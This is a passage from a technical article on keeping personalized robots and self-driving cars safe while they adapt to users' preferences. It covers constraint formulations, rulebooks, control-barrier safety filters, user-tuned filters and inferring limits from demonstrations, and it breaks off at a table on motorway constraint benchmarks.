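An aggressive instruction led to about four more failures per hundred routes when the weights changed, but made almost no difference when they were fixed. The results have no margins of error, but they suggest that the changing weights caused most of the extra failures here and the relaxed threshold rather few. The effect also varied between drivers. In emergency-braking scenes, an aggressive instruction cut the driving score from 95.10 to 84.02 for one driver's profile, while three others lost two points or less. The researchers regard the overall drop as modest next to a gain of almost 19% in efficiency. That may be a fair trade for the person in the car, but a cyclist on the same road bears the extra risk without sharing the gain.

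### Five ways to write the requirement

Engineers have more than two options. Five forms are common, and they allow different kinds of harm.

| Form | Requirement | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted cost | Maximize reward minus w × danger | Any amount of danger, if the reward is high enough |
| Expected budget | Average danger at most d | Rare disasters, if other trips are safe |
| Limit on the probability of violation | Break the rule on at most a set share of trips | Violations of any size within that share |
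| Limit at every step | Never exceed the limit at any moment | Nothing over the limit, but sometimes no action complies |
| Strict priority | Reduce the most important violation first, then the next, and consider reward last | Only violations that no available action avoids, or that prevent a more important one |

A budget that limits only the expected number of collisions can still allow them regularly. If the budget is 0.01 collisions per trip, a robot that collides on one trip in a hundred complies. At ten trips a day, it would collide once every ten days on average. If trips are independent, the chance of at least one collision in any 100 trips is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

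The budget also allows risk to be concentrated in a few situations, because it limits only the average. If the child is in the corridor on one trip in ten, the robot could pose no risk on the other nine trips and have a 10% chance of hitting the child on that one. The average risk is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is within the budget. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that such a budget can't guarantee safety in any particular situation, because it pools risk from all situations into one constraint. It proposes training a network that gives each situation its own multiplier.

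*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) points out that when a safety budget applies only to the average, the best policy may mix rare catastrophes with needless caution. In a simulated driving task, an agent with such a budget kept its average just under it but often exceeded it on single runs, sometimes reaching more than double the budget. An agent penalized only for the excess over the budget went over much less and gave up only a little reward. The method also takes the budget as an input, so a robot's maker could tighten it without retraining, and users could loosen it if the maker gave them access.

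A limit on the probability of violation restricts how often a robot breaks a rule. To obey the limit, the robot needs to track the cost it has accumulated during a trip, and *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds that total to the robot's description of its situation. But the limit doesn't restrict how severe a violation can be. If the robot must stay below 1 m/s on 99% of trips, it can go at 1.1 m/s or at 3 m/s on the remaining 1%. A limit on the average cost of the worst 1% of trips would distinguish these cases.

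A limit that applies at every step, with no averaging, is the same as an expected budget of zero, because costs can't be negative and any violation with a real chance of happening would push the average above zero. Such a limit works best on things the robot controls directly, such as its speed. Engineers can't guarantee that a robot will never touch a child, because the child also moves. But the robot can always stay below 1 m/s when a child is within two metres, provided it detects the child and has time to slow down. Engineers often enforce rules like this with a safety filter, which checks each intended action and changes it if it would lead to an unsafe state.

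### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes rulebooks, a method based on strict priority that Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule scores how badly a possible outcome violates a requirement, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. If the rules form a single ranked list, the car compares two outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. Rules can come from traffic law, local culture or consumer expectations, according to *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021). Some pairs of rules may be unranked, which leaves designers free to choose.

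In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. In a variant, there is an oncoming vehicle in the other lane. The designers can split the collision rule in two and rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause, in which case the car hits the obstacle in its own lane. The order of the rules determines who bears a risk, and Censi and colleagues suggest that national regulations should ideally set it after public debate.

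Rulebooks suit personalization because a user's wishes can be ranked last. Censi and colleagues proved that adding a rule in last place never reverses a preference that the existing rules have settled. A user's preference for speed then decides only between outcomes that are equally good under every higher rule. The researchers also suggest learning some details from data, such as how much clearance to leave around obstacles, and argue that the car can adapt without compromising safety because the safety rules stay on top. This holds only if safety doesn't depend on the learned details. If the car learned how much clearance to give pedestrians from users' driving, even a top-priority rule would protect pedestrians only as much as those users already did.

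Strict priority also makes the balance between safety and usefulness depend heavily on each rule's threshold. If the top rule for the coffee robot counted any chance of hitting the child, the robot would never leave the kitchen, because no lower-priority benefit could outweigh even the smallest increase in risk. If the rule counted only speeds above a slow walking pace near the child, many trips would satisfy it, and the user's wishes would decide among them.

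Because ranked rules take time to compute, engineers often imitate them with weights. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) studied this shortcut at Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary. At every planning step, an exact planner with separate levels for safety, law and comfort solves four problems in a row, one for each level and one for performance, while a planner with weights solves only one. A common rule of thumb is to make each weight much larger than the next, for example 100, 10 and 1. On recorded driving data, the researchers calculated weights that would reproduce the ranking, and these were nearly equal in nine of eleven types of scene. Where the data restricted the choice, comfort needed a weight of about 89, compared with 10 under the rule of thumb.

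No single set of weights stayed correct throughout an episode, and the typical set was already wrong at the next sampled moment. The theory covers only problems with a convenient mathematical structure, and the driving tests were in simulation. Even so, the result weakens the common assumption that a large enough weight on safety amounts to putting safety first.

The shape of the penalty also matters. In the speed example, suppose the user has a = 4 and the limit is 1 m/s. If the robot loses w × (v − 1) points for exceeding the limit, it stays at exactly 1 m/s once w is above 4. If it loses w × (v − 1)² points, the best speed is 1 + 2/w, which is 1.02 m/s at w = 100 and never reaches 1, because the square of a small excess is tiny. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The penalty without the square holds the limit exactly only if w exceeds a, so a user who is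 keener on speed again requires a larger w.

### The argument for constraints

Ramirez and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't use fixed penalties for requirements that are truly non-negotiable. They give three reasons.

One problem is that a suitable weight may not exist. In their example, any weight below 1 makes the program ignore the limit, and any weight above 1 makes it stay far below the limit and perform much worse. This is consistent with the proof by Paternain and colleagues, which lets the robot blend policies, whereas many systems have to settle on a single solution. A robot that must keep to one route through the house, for example, can't blend two routes, whatever the weight.

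Another reason to treat safety as a limit is that a suitable weight can be hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues trained a program to sort items into two classes, requiring it to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 weights across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for adjusting a multiplier, 15 hit the target. The multiplier version reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. A finer search might well have found a good weight, as they acknowledge, but each attempt requires another training run. For a personalized robot, the search might have to start again for each user.

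Their last reason is accountability. Someone who relaxes a stated limit visibly changes the requirement, but they could pass off lowering a weight as routine tuning. This is probably the most important reason for third parties, because a neighbour or an inspector can check whether a robot stays below 1 m/s near children but can't do much with a danger weight of 0.35.

Ramirez and colleagues also discuss five objections. One objection is that some requirements are really preferences, which a sharp limit would misrepresent. They agree and recommend penalties for those. They also consider the objection that penalties are simpler to use and often work well enough. They reply that adjustable multipliers added only about 2% to 5% to training time in their tests, and that an acceptable compromise isn't the same as meeting a requirement.

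The other two objections are more serious for robots. Constrained problems can be hard to solve, and training may swing back and forth or fail to settle. A limit that holds on the training data may also fail on new data. Ramirez and colleagues answer that penalties have the same weaknesses. That is a fair reply to someone choosing between the two, but writing a limit into the training problem still doesn't guarantee that the finished robot will obey it, for example around a child in a house unlike any in the training data.

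Defenders of penalties can point to a proof that they work in some cases. In *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, Ni, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that earns a bonus for reaching its goal, loses points for things such as fuel use, and takes a penalty that ends the run if it breaks a safety limit. They proved that, in a system without random disturbances, the best policy obeys the limit if the penalty is larger than the bonus and the points lost along the way can't add up to more than the bonus. They also warned that very large penalties make training unstable. This is useful guidance for an ordinary robot, but a personalized robot's bonus comes from its user, so a user who cares more about getting coffee could push the bonus above a penalty that used to be large enough.

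### What a hard limit costs

Hard limits can make it harder to achieve other goals. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) measured this tradeoff in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost*, using a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump. The controller had to keep the temperature within comfortable bounds and use as little energy as possible. They wrote the bounds as a hard constraint and as a weighted cost, trying twelve different weights. They tested both forms with controllers that plan ahead using a model of the house and with controllers that learn by trial and error.

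For the planning controllers, the hard form used 6.8% more energy than the soft form at its largest weight and violated the bounds 33% less. For the two kinds of learning controller, it used 33% and 30% more energy and violated the bounds 43% and 11% less, respectively. Towards the hard end of the range, the energy needed to avoid one more degree-hour of discomfort rose about a hundredfold.

Every controller with the hard form still broke the bounds some of the time, though. The house had no cooling and could start a test outside the bounds, so no controller could comply at every moment. In the learning controllers, the multiplier rose to the researchers' cap of 100, while the planning controllers used a fixed weight of 1,000. In both cases, the hard limit was in effect a very large weight, and a different cap would have changed the energy figures for the learning controllers.

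The study is good evidence that stricter limits require greater sacrifices as violations approach zero, and a delivery robot would probably face the same pattern. The study doesn't show whether those sacrifices are worthwhile. The people in the house both pay for the energy and feel the cold, so they can reasonably accept a slightly cool evening to save money. In the corridor, however, the user would be accepting a risk that someone else gets burned.

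### When no action satisfies every limit

Critics of hard limits can also argue that it is sometimes impossible to obey them all. Suppose a child runs out of a doorway as the robot passes with a full cup of coffee. Braking hard spills the coffee, swerving hits the wall, and carrying on hits the child. If the robot has separate limits against all three, it has no permitted action, and the constrained problem has no solution. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing is often a sign that no solution exists, which at least gives engineers a warning during training.

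A robot that finds no permitted action may freeze, which can also be dangerous. A robot that stops in the corridor may leave a hot drink within the child's reach, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash.

Rulebooks are a good reply to this. Censi and colleagues use "no concept of infeasibility", because a car has to do something even when every outcome is terrible. Their rules measure how serious a violation is as well as whether one occurs. For example, the rule on collisions with people can count the energy that reaches human bodies, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can. Stopping is then one of the actions to be compared under the rules. The coffee robot could spill the drink away from the child, because preventing a burn ranks above keeping the floor dry. This is compatible with a hard constraint as long as a safety requirement gives way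 only to a more important safety requirement, and never to the user's convenience.

Better design can also make these emergencies rarer. If the robot slows down before every doorway it can't see through, it will usually have room to stop, though the user loses a few seconds on every trip.

A more basic objection is that every useful robot imposes some risk. Even a slow robot might trip someone, and the only way to eliminate the risk is to leave the robot switched off. Any workable limit must therefore allow some risk, and whoever sets it has weighed safety against usefulness. On this view, a hard limit is only a penalty that someone set earlier. The speed example partly supports the objection, because a limit of 1 m/s has the same effect as a penalty of 1 for one user and 2 for another.

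It still matters who weighs the danger and when. With a fixed price, the danger a child may face depends on how keen the user is on each trip. With a limit, someone decides this once for every home. Keener users lose more under a limit, however. Slowing from 2 m/s to 1 m/s means the user with a = 4 loses four points of value, while the user with a = 2 loses nothing, having already chosen 1 m/s at a price of 1.

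That loss is hard to defend if the user needs the speed for a good reason, such as getting an inhaler during an asthma attack. A maker could let the limit depend on circumstances that others can check, for example 1 m/s normally and 1.5 m/s in a medical emergency. The strength of the user's preference is a poor basis for the limit, because an impatient coffee drinker could produce the same learned reward as someone struggling to breathe.

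## How can a limit hold while the robot keeps adapting?

A personalized robot's policy may change every week, and any of those changes could undo the caution it learned in the factory. Nobody can test every new policy in every home. Engineers can instead put a safety filter between the policy and the motors. As the policy adapts to the user's feedback, the filter stays the same and continues to limit the robot's actions.

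### How a safety filter works

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, describe a typical filter as having three parts: a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a rule for when to intervene. In the corridor, the filter would repeat these steps many times a second:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as rolling forward at 1.5 m/s.
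2. The monitor predicts the effect, using the measured distance to the child and a model of how the robot moves.
3. If the robot would stay in a safe state, it carries out the proposal unchanged.
4. If not, the filter finds the safe action closest to the proposal, perhaps 1.07 m/s, and the robot does that instead.

Choosing the closest safe action keeps as much of the user's preferred style as the limit allows. A filter that stopped the robot at every risk might protect the child just as well, but it would make the robot jerky and slow for everyone.

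To define which actions are safe, engineers often use a control barrier function, written h. This is a number calculated from the state of the robot and its surroundings. It is positive when there is room to spare, zero at the edge of safety and negative once the robot has broken the limit. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the action, and α is a positive number that sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. More generally, α can be a function of h, but it is often a constant, as in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation on mobile robots.

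Suppose the margin h is the distance to the child minus 0.5 m, and the robot rolls straight towards a child who is standing still. The margin then shrinks at the robot's speed v, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ α·h. With α = 1 per second, the robot may move at up to 1.5 m/s when it is 2 m away and up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away. At 0.5 m, h is zero and the robot may not come any closer.

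The condition works because the margin h can shrink no faster than in proportion to its current size. After t seconds, h is still at least e^(−αt) times its starting value, so it never reaches zero. A robot that starts 2 m from the child is therefore still at least 0.70 m away after two seconds, even if its user prefers it to move fast.

A larger α makes the filter more permissive. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses α to adjust the filter between intervening early and intervening only at the edge of the safe set. With α = 2, the robot could move at 1 m/s when it is 1 m from the child, twice as fast as before. But it would also have to brake harder, because a robot that follows v = α·h decelerates at α·v. At 1.5 m/s, it would need to brake at 1.5 m/s² with α = 1 and at 3 m/s² with α = 2.

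Only movement towards the child reduces the margin. Suppose the robot is 1 m from the child, with α = 1, and its planned velocity is 1.5 m/s at 60 degrees to the child's direction. It would approach the child at 0.75 m/s, but the limit is 0.5 m/s. The filter cuts the approach speed by 0.25 m/s and leaves the sideways speed at 1.3 m/s, so the robot swings slightly wider and hardly slows down. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-line formula for this correction when there is a single limit, so the filter takes little computation.

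### A stopping example

The simple version above assumes that the robot can change speed at once. A real robot takes time to react and has limited brakes. Suppose the delay is 0.2 s and the robot can brake at 2 m/s². To stop before reaching a stationary person at distance d, it must satisfy

v·0.2 + v²/4 ≤ d

The first term is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake. The second is the braking distance, v² divided by twice the deceleration. Solving for v gives

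v ≤ −0.4 + √(0.16 + 4d)

The barrier function is h = d − 0.2v − v²/4, and the robot can still stop in time exactly when h is zero or more.

| Distance to the person | Highest speed allowed | User who likes 1 m/s gets | User who likes 1.5 m/s gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0.68 m/s | 0.68 m/s | 0.68 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.07 m/s | 1 m/s | 1.07 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.64 m/s | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 2 m | 2.46 m/s | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |

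The faster user's robot moves at 1.5 m/s whenever the person is at least 0.86 m away. At shorter distances, the two users' robots behave more and more alike. Feedback does not change the values in the second column.

The rule covers only collisions. It allows almost 2.5 m/s at 2 m, which could frighten a child, so a maker might also add a fixed speed cap. Braking at 2 m/s² tilts the coffee's surface by about 11 degrees, enough to spill from a full mug, and the filter won't prevent this unless an engineer accounts for it in h.

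### Letting the user tune the filter

A very cautious filter can stop a robot from getting anywhere, and people may disagree about how cautious it should be. Safety-aware preference-based learning lets the user decide. Cosner, Tucker and colleagues tested it in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) on a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles to a goal at no more than 0.3 m/s.

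Their filter had four adjustable settings: α, an allowance for the robot not following its commands exactly, and two margins for errors in the measured positions of obstacles. In each round the robot tried three combinations of settings, and the user said which they preferred and labelled each one safe or unsafe. A program combined both kinds of answer into one estimated score and chose the next settings from those it predicted the user would call safe. The program could still choose unsafe settings by mistake, which the researchers accepted because they considered such settings undesirable rather than catastrophic.

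The learning took 30 rounds in simulation, 7 in a laboratory and 3 outdoors on grass, or 120 trials in all. Cosner and colleagues refer only to "the user" and give no number of participants, so the experiment can't show how much people differ. With margins calculated for the worst case, the simulated robot was safe but failed to reach its goal, which shows why someone might want to adjust the filter. With the learned settings, it walked between the obstacles, after only minor safety violations during learning.

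The user's preferred α rose from 3 in simulation to 4 indoors and 5 outdoors, the highest value available, making the filter more permissive in one respect each time. The researchers had calculated that the worst case required a value of 0.485 for the margin that grows with speed, but they capped the search at 0.05. No setting the user could choose therefore kept the full worst-case guarantee, though all of them provided some protection.

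Letting the user tune safety margins is reasonable for a slow robot among boxes. But if the obstacle is a child, the user would be deciding how much of someone else's safety margin to give up. A maker could use the same method more safely by fixing the margins around people and letting the user tune only those around furniture.

### Adapting only among permitted plans

Coloring Between the Lines, the method that Silver and colleagues used for their feeding robot, keeps the user's preferences separate from the safety limits. The robot searches for a plan that meets a list of requirements, some fixed by engineers and others learned from the user.

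The robot starts with a list of fixed requirements and can only add to it as it learns from the user. Any plan that satisfies the longer list also satisfies the original one, so nothing the user teaches the robot can make a forbidden plan acceptable. To learn quickly, the robot tries plans when it is least sure how the user will react, but it chooses only from plans that meet the fixed requirements. In a simulated bedroom, it might offer a user *The Double Helix* to find out whether they like nonfiction, while keeping its arm clear of obstacles.

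Silver and colleagues tested the method in three simulated tasks: cooking, cleaning and fetching books. The method personalized faster and better than four simpler methods. They then showed 60 people five imagined meals on a website and asked them to compare the robot's choices with those of a version that didn't learn. Participants significantly preferred the learning version at every meal after the first. One participant then ate the fifth meal with a real robot, which moved the plate, and later a drink, to keep the view clear.

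When the learned requirements can't all be met, the robot drops them and plans again with only the fixed ones. The researchers tested this in the cooking task by making ingredients scarce. With the fallback, the robot always served a meal but met the user's preferences only 21% of the time. Without it, the robot's preference score was 95%, but it served a meal in only 31% of tasks. Under the same rule, the coffee robot would deliver late if delivering on time were dangerous.

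These experiments measured satisfaction, not whether the fixed requirements prevented injuries. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on how well engineers write those requirements. They also point out that some preferences don't fit the format, such as wanting the robot to be as fast as safety permits. Unlike a choice between ketchup and barbecue sauce, that goal would have the robot spend much of its time right at the limit, where a small mistake in the limit matters most.

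### Ignoring preferences when risk is high

A car's surroundings change too quickly for it to list every requirement at every moment. *RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving system that follows the user's style only when risk is low. The system calculates a risk value between 0 and 1 for each nearby vehicle and uses the higher of the values for the vehicles in front and behind. Below 0.75, the user's preferences come first. At 0.75 or above, the car ignores the user's style and repeats an action that worked in an identical situation. If it has no such action, a language model chooses one, where possible from a set narrowed down by fixed rules.

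The user teaches the car by correcting it. The system shows the current risks and its intended action, and the user can choose a different one, such as accelerating. The system stores the correction as a general rule, for example "accelerate if the risk in front is below 0.6". One session of about 20 decisions was enough to produce a style the researchers call Sporty. They don't say how many people took part in the personalization test.

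In a simulated four-lane highway, the Sporty style raised the average speed from 16.90 to 19.39 m/s (about 61 to 70 km/h). The share of 30-second drives without a collision fell from 100% to 80%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the style works "without critically compromising safety", and it had fewer collisions than a faster style from a rival system, which completed only 57% of its drives. But a crash in one drive out of five is a very poor result for a system meant to keep preferences away from dangerous situations.

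The design of the threshold probably explains part of this. The threshold applies only to the current risk, whereas a barrier function also limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. The car makes one decision a second and travels 19 m in that time at the Sporty speed. A user's rule can therefore speed the car up while the risk is 0.7, so that the safety rules have to handle an emergency a second later with less room to brake. To prevent this, the system would have to check whether the car could still brake in time after following the preference.

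Chen and colleagues also tested the system on 53 risky lane changes from recordings of German highways. Expert reviewers judged its decision safer than the human driver's in 45 cases (84.9%), about as safe in 5 and less safe in 3. This is encouraging for the underlying system, but the test didn't include the Sporty style, so it doesn't show how safe personalization is.

### Filtering the robot or training it to be safe

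Engineers can also build the limit into training, so that the policy learns to propose safe actions by itself. Yang and colleagues combined both approaches. While the policy trained in simulation, a filter corrected its unsafe actions, and each correction reduced the policy's reward. They then measured how often different versions reached a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random layouts.

| What the policy trained with | Success with a filter afterwards | Success without one |
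|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with a filter alone did worse once the filter was removed than one never trained for safety. It had learned to head for the goal and rely on the filter to steer it round obstacles. Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) saw the same thing in *Guided by Guardrails*, where a small wheeled robot trained behind a filter drove straight through the obstacle area once they switched the filter off. They got better results by gradually reducing the filter's influence during training until the policy acted alone.

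Yang and colleagues then tested a humanoid without any filter. It walked round obstacles even when commanded to walk straight towards them, and it climbed 30 cm steps that a policy without the safety training tripped on. They left the filter out because a humanoid has limited computing power and noisy sensors can cause a filter to make errors. But in their navigation test, removing the filter increased even the best policy's failure rate from 1% to 7.3%.

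Continued learning at home is another reason to keep the filter. Safety training makes a particular policy cautious, but a few months of feedback from an impatient user could undo that. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), a paper on keeping small drones apart when satellite positioning is poor, points out that a filter on actions has a guarantee "independent of the policy's behavior", so the guarantee can hold while the policy changes. The paper also found that the filter, which looked only one step ahead, kept interrupting the multi-step manoeuvres the drones had learned.

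Training the policy together with its filter can reduce such conflicts. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter during and after training, so that the policy learns strategies that rarely trigger it. *FAITH* (2026) does this without putting any safety term in the task reward. That would suit personalization, because engineers wouldn't have to retune a safety weight each time a user wanted more speed.

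Another option is to give the policy the limit as an input. Nguyen and colleagues describe a humanoid that received a safe force limit varying at random between 5 and 15 newtons during training. A maker could then lower the limit for a frail person without retraining the robot. But the policy has only learned to follow the limit, so a separate check on the force would still be sensible.

### What the guarantee assumes

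A barrier function guarantees safety only if the robot's information about the world is correct, and the stopping example shows how much can go wrong when it isn't.

Suppose the robot measures the distance to the child as 1 m when it is really 0.8 m. It sets its speed limit at 1.64 m/s, brakes from that speed as planned, and hits the child at about 0.9 m/s. Subtracting 20 cm from every measurement would prevent this, and the robot could still go at 1.43 m/s when it measured 1 m. Cosner and colleagues' margins for measurement error serve the same purpose. No such margin helps if the camera misses the child altogether. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) tested a filter that used a camera on the robot. It notes that the researchers who developed an earlier humanoid filter had assumed they knew the layout of the surroundings and left perception for later.

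The filter also needs a correct model of how everything moves. If the child walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot must allow for the distance the child covers before it stops. When the child is 1 m away, this lowers the robot's highest safe speed from 1.64 to 0.87 m/s, and at 0.5 m from 1.07 to 0.38 m/s. Even then, the child can walk into the robot after it has stopped. *Can I join you?* (2026) reports a similar problem with a group of robots in which a person steered one by remote control. The filter could correct only the others, and it treated the steered robot as standing still between updates. The researchers therefore call the filter "a safety intervention rather than a guarantee of collision-free behavior".

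Finally, the robot must be able to do what the filter asks. On a wet floor that halved its braking to 1 m/s², a robot moving at 1.64 m/s that started to react 1 m from a stationary child would hit the child at about 1.2 m/s. In *A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Janwani, Daş and colleagues (2023) criticise safety-aware preference-based learning because it doesn't formally account for the motors' limits, so the filter might find no safe action in time.

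Before allowing an action, the filter in their own method simulates an emergency manoeuvre within the robot's actual limits and checks that it would still work. The stopping rule is a simple case in which the manoeuvre is full braking. Janwani and colleagues gave a tracked vehicle three manoeuvres, such as turning away from an obstacle or backing off in a straight line, and trained a program to predict which one the driver would want. It matched the driver's choice 97% of the time. Because the vehicle switches manoeuvres only after checking that the new one is safe, a wrong prediction inconveniences the driver but doesn't endanger anyone. The researchers demonstrated this only with a stationary traffic cone, but it is a promising way to personalize how a robot avoids danger without changing how much danger it accepts.

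### Feedback on filtered behaviour

A filter can also cause the software to learn the user's preferences incorrectly, because the user reacts to what the robot did, which may differ from what the policy proposed.

Suppose the child is 0.5 m away and the policy proposes speeds of 1.5 and 2 m/s on different trips. The filter reduces both to 1.07 m/s, so the user sees no difference and picks between them at random. If the software attributes those choices to the proposed speeds, it concludes that the user doesn't care about speed above 1.5 m/s. Cao and colleagues describe the same problem in ordinary robot training, where different unsafe proposals lead to the same filtered action, so the learner can't tell them apart. The guide *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the part of the software that estimates rewards on the action the robot actually carried out.

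That solves only part of the problem, because the software also needs correct information about which options were available. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they didn't notice the cheap ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they prefer to pay more.

The same can happen when a user steers the coffee robot by remote control with the filter on. Suppose the robot is trying to work out whether the user likes speed, with a reward of 2v, or dislikes it, with a reward of −2v. The filter allows 0.5 and 1 m/s but blocks 1.5 and 2 m/s, and the user picks 1 m/s. Freedman and colleagues use a version of the Bradley–Terry model for any number of options:

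P(choice) = exp(reward of the choice) / sum of exp(reward) over all the options

| Options the robot assumes | Chance of picking 1 m/s if the user likes speed | Chance if the user dislikes speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 m/s (correct) | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 m/s (wrong) | 9% | 24% |

The user chose the fastest speed available. With the correct options, that choice favours "likes speed" by 2.7 to 1, but with the wrong ones it favours "dislikes speed" by the same odds. The robot used the wrong options and so learned the opposite of what the user wanted.

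Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes in small simulated worlds. The mistakes often made no difference to the robot's behaviour. They did the most harm when each side had options the other lacked and the best option was unavailable to the person. A filter usually creates a milder case, in which the robot only assumes that the person has too many options. But in one test of a milder case, the simulated person failed to consider a single path, which would have avoided the lava, and the robot drew badly wrong conclusions about the reward.

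A robot that underestimates its user's preferred speed is annoying but safe. Complaints can also make it overestimate that speed. Suppose the user wants 1.5 m/s, the child is usually 0.5 m away when the robot passes, and each complaint of "too slow" raises the robot's target speed by 0.1 m/s. The filter holds the robot at 1.07 m/s, so the complaints continue. After ten of them, the target has risen from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s. The next time the child stands 2 m away, the robot passes at 2.46 m/s, which is the most the filter allows at that distance and almost 1 m/s faster than the user wanted.

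To avoid this, the robot should record the limit in force with each piece of feedback. A complaint made while the filter is slowing the robot shows only that the user would like to go faster than the limit, so it shouldn't raise a target speed that already exceeds the limit. The robot could also tell the user when it is slowing down for the child. The drivers in Schwager and colleagues' simulator were annoyed that nothing on the dashboard explained the car's speed, and a user who doesn't know about the filter will naturally blame the robot's driving style.

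## Can a robot learn the limits from people?

A filter enforces only the limits that engineers write into it, and engineers can't foresee every home. They may know that a robot should slow down near children, but not that the children in one house play behind the sofa. The people who live there know this and walk round that spot. Constraint inference means working out such limits from people's behaviour or judgements, by finding which actions or places they treat as forbidden.

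### The route nobody takes

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known reward, such as points for a short route, and use it to predict which behaviour should be common. If people never do something that the reward makes attractive, a constraint may be stopping them. The method assumes that people choose among the permitted routes with some noise, following the same many-option version of the Bradley–Terry model that Freedman and colleagues used. Forbidding a route therefore raises the probability of every route that remains. The constraint that best explains people's choices is the one that rules out the largest share of the expected behaviour without ruling out anything they actually did.

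Suppose a home has four equally good routes from the kitchen to the desk, and one crosses the play area. With no constraint, the user should take each route a quarter of the time, so the chance that ten recorded trips would all avoid the play area is 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%. If the play area is forbidden, each of the other routes has a probability of one third, which makes those ten trips (4/3)¹⁰, or about 18, times more likely.

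The strength of this evidence depends on how accurate the reward is. The table shows what happens if the play-area route is slightly better or worse than the other three.

| Reward of the play-area route compared with the others | Share of trips that should use it | Chance that ten trips avoid it by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point more | 48% | 0.2% |
| The same | 25% | 5.6% |
| 1 point less | 11% | 31% |

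Ten trips that avoid a route are weak evidence that it is forbidden if the route was unattractive anyway. In a simulated grid, Scobee and Sastry's method missed a forbidden move for this reason, since hardly anyone would have chosen it. This is a serious difficulty for a personalized robot, because it is also trying to learn the user's reward and so may not know which routes the user finds unattractive.

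The method can also find too many constraints. Without a stopping rule, it would forbid everything that people hadn't done. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time and stop when the next would improve the fit by less than a set amount per trip. Suppose the user goes by the hall on all ten trips. Forbidding the play area improves the fit by ln(4/3), or 0.29, per trip, and forbidding the other two unused routes adds 0.41 and then 0.69. All three gains exceed Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, so the robot would conclude that only the hall is allowed. Because the rule measures improvement per trip, the robot would conclude the same after a single trip.

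Scobee and Sastry also tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked round an obstacle on the floor. They had estimated the reward from walks without the obstacle. The method correctly detected something in the middle of the floor, but it also marked as off-limits three squares that the obstacle didn't cover.

A single reckless trip has the opposite effect, because a hard constraint gives any trip through the play area a probability of zero and so cannot fit a record that contains one. This holds even if the user avoided the play area on 99 trips out of 100. If the user were choosing at random among four equally good routes, one of which crosses the play area, the chance of crossing at most once in 100 trips would be about 1 in 90 billion, so this user is clearly avoiding it. But the method cannot represent a rule that someone has broken once, so one hurried trip is enough to remove the child's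 protection. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it.

### From a grid to a motorway

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning applies the same idea to robots that move freely instead of from square to square. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a loop:

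1. The program trains a policy to earn the highest reward under its current guess at the constraints.
2. It compares the policy's behaviour with the demonstrations.
3. It marks as forbidden the places where the policy goes and people don't.
4. It repeats these steps until the policy behaves like the people.

Many versions use a neural network that scores each action in each situation from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be allowed. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses demonstrations to learn a control barrier function, which a safety filter could enforce.

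Testing such methods requires demonstrations that obey a known limit. Recordings of real drivers are unsuitable because nobody knows exactly which limits the drivers were observing. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained programs to obey a known limit, recorded them, and tested whether four methods could infer the limit from the recordings. In the driving task, the surrounding traffic came from recordings of German motorways. The limit was either a top speed of 40 m/s (144 km/h) or a gap of at least 20 m to other cars. The table shows how often the resulting policies broke the limit in 100 test drives.

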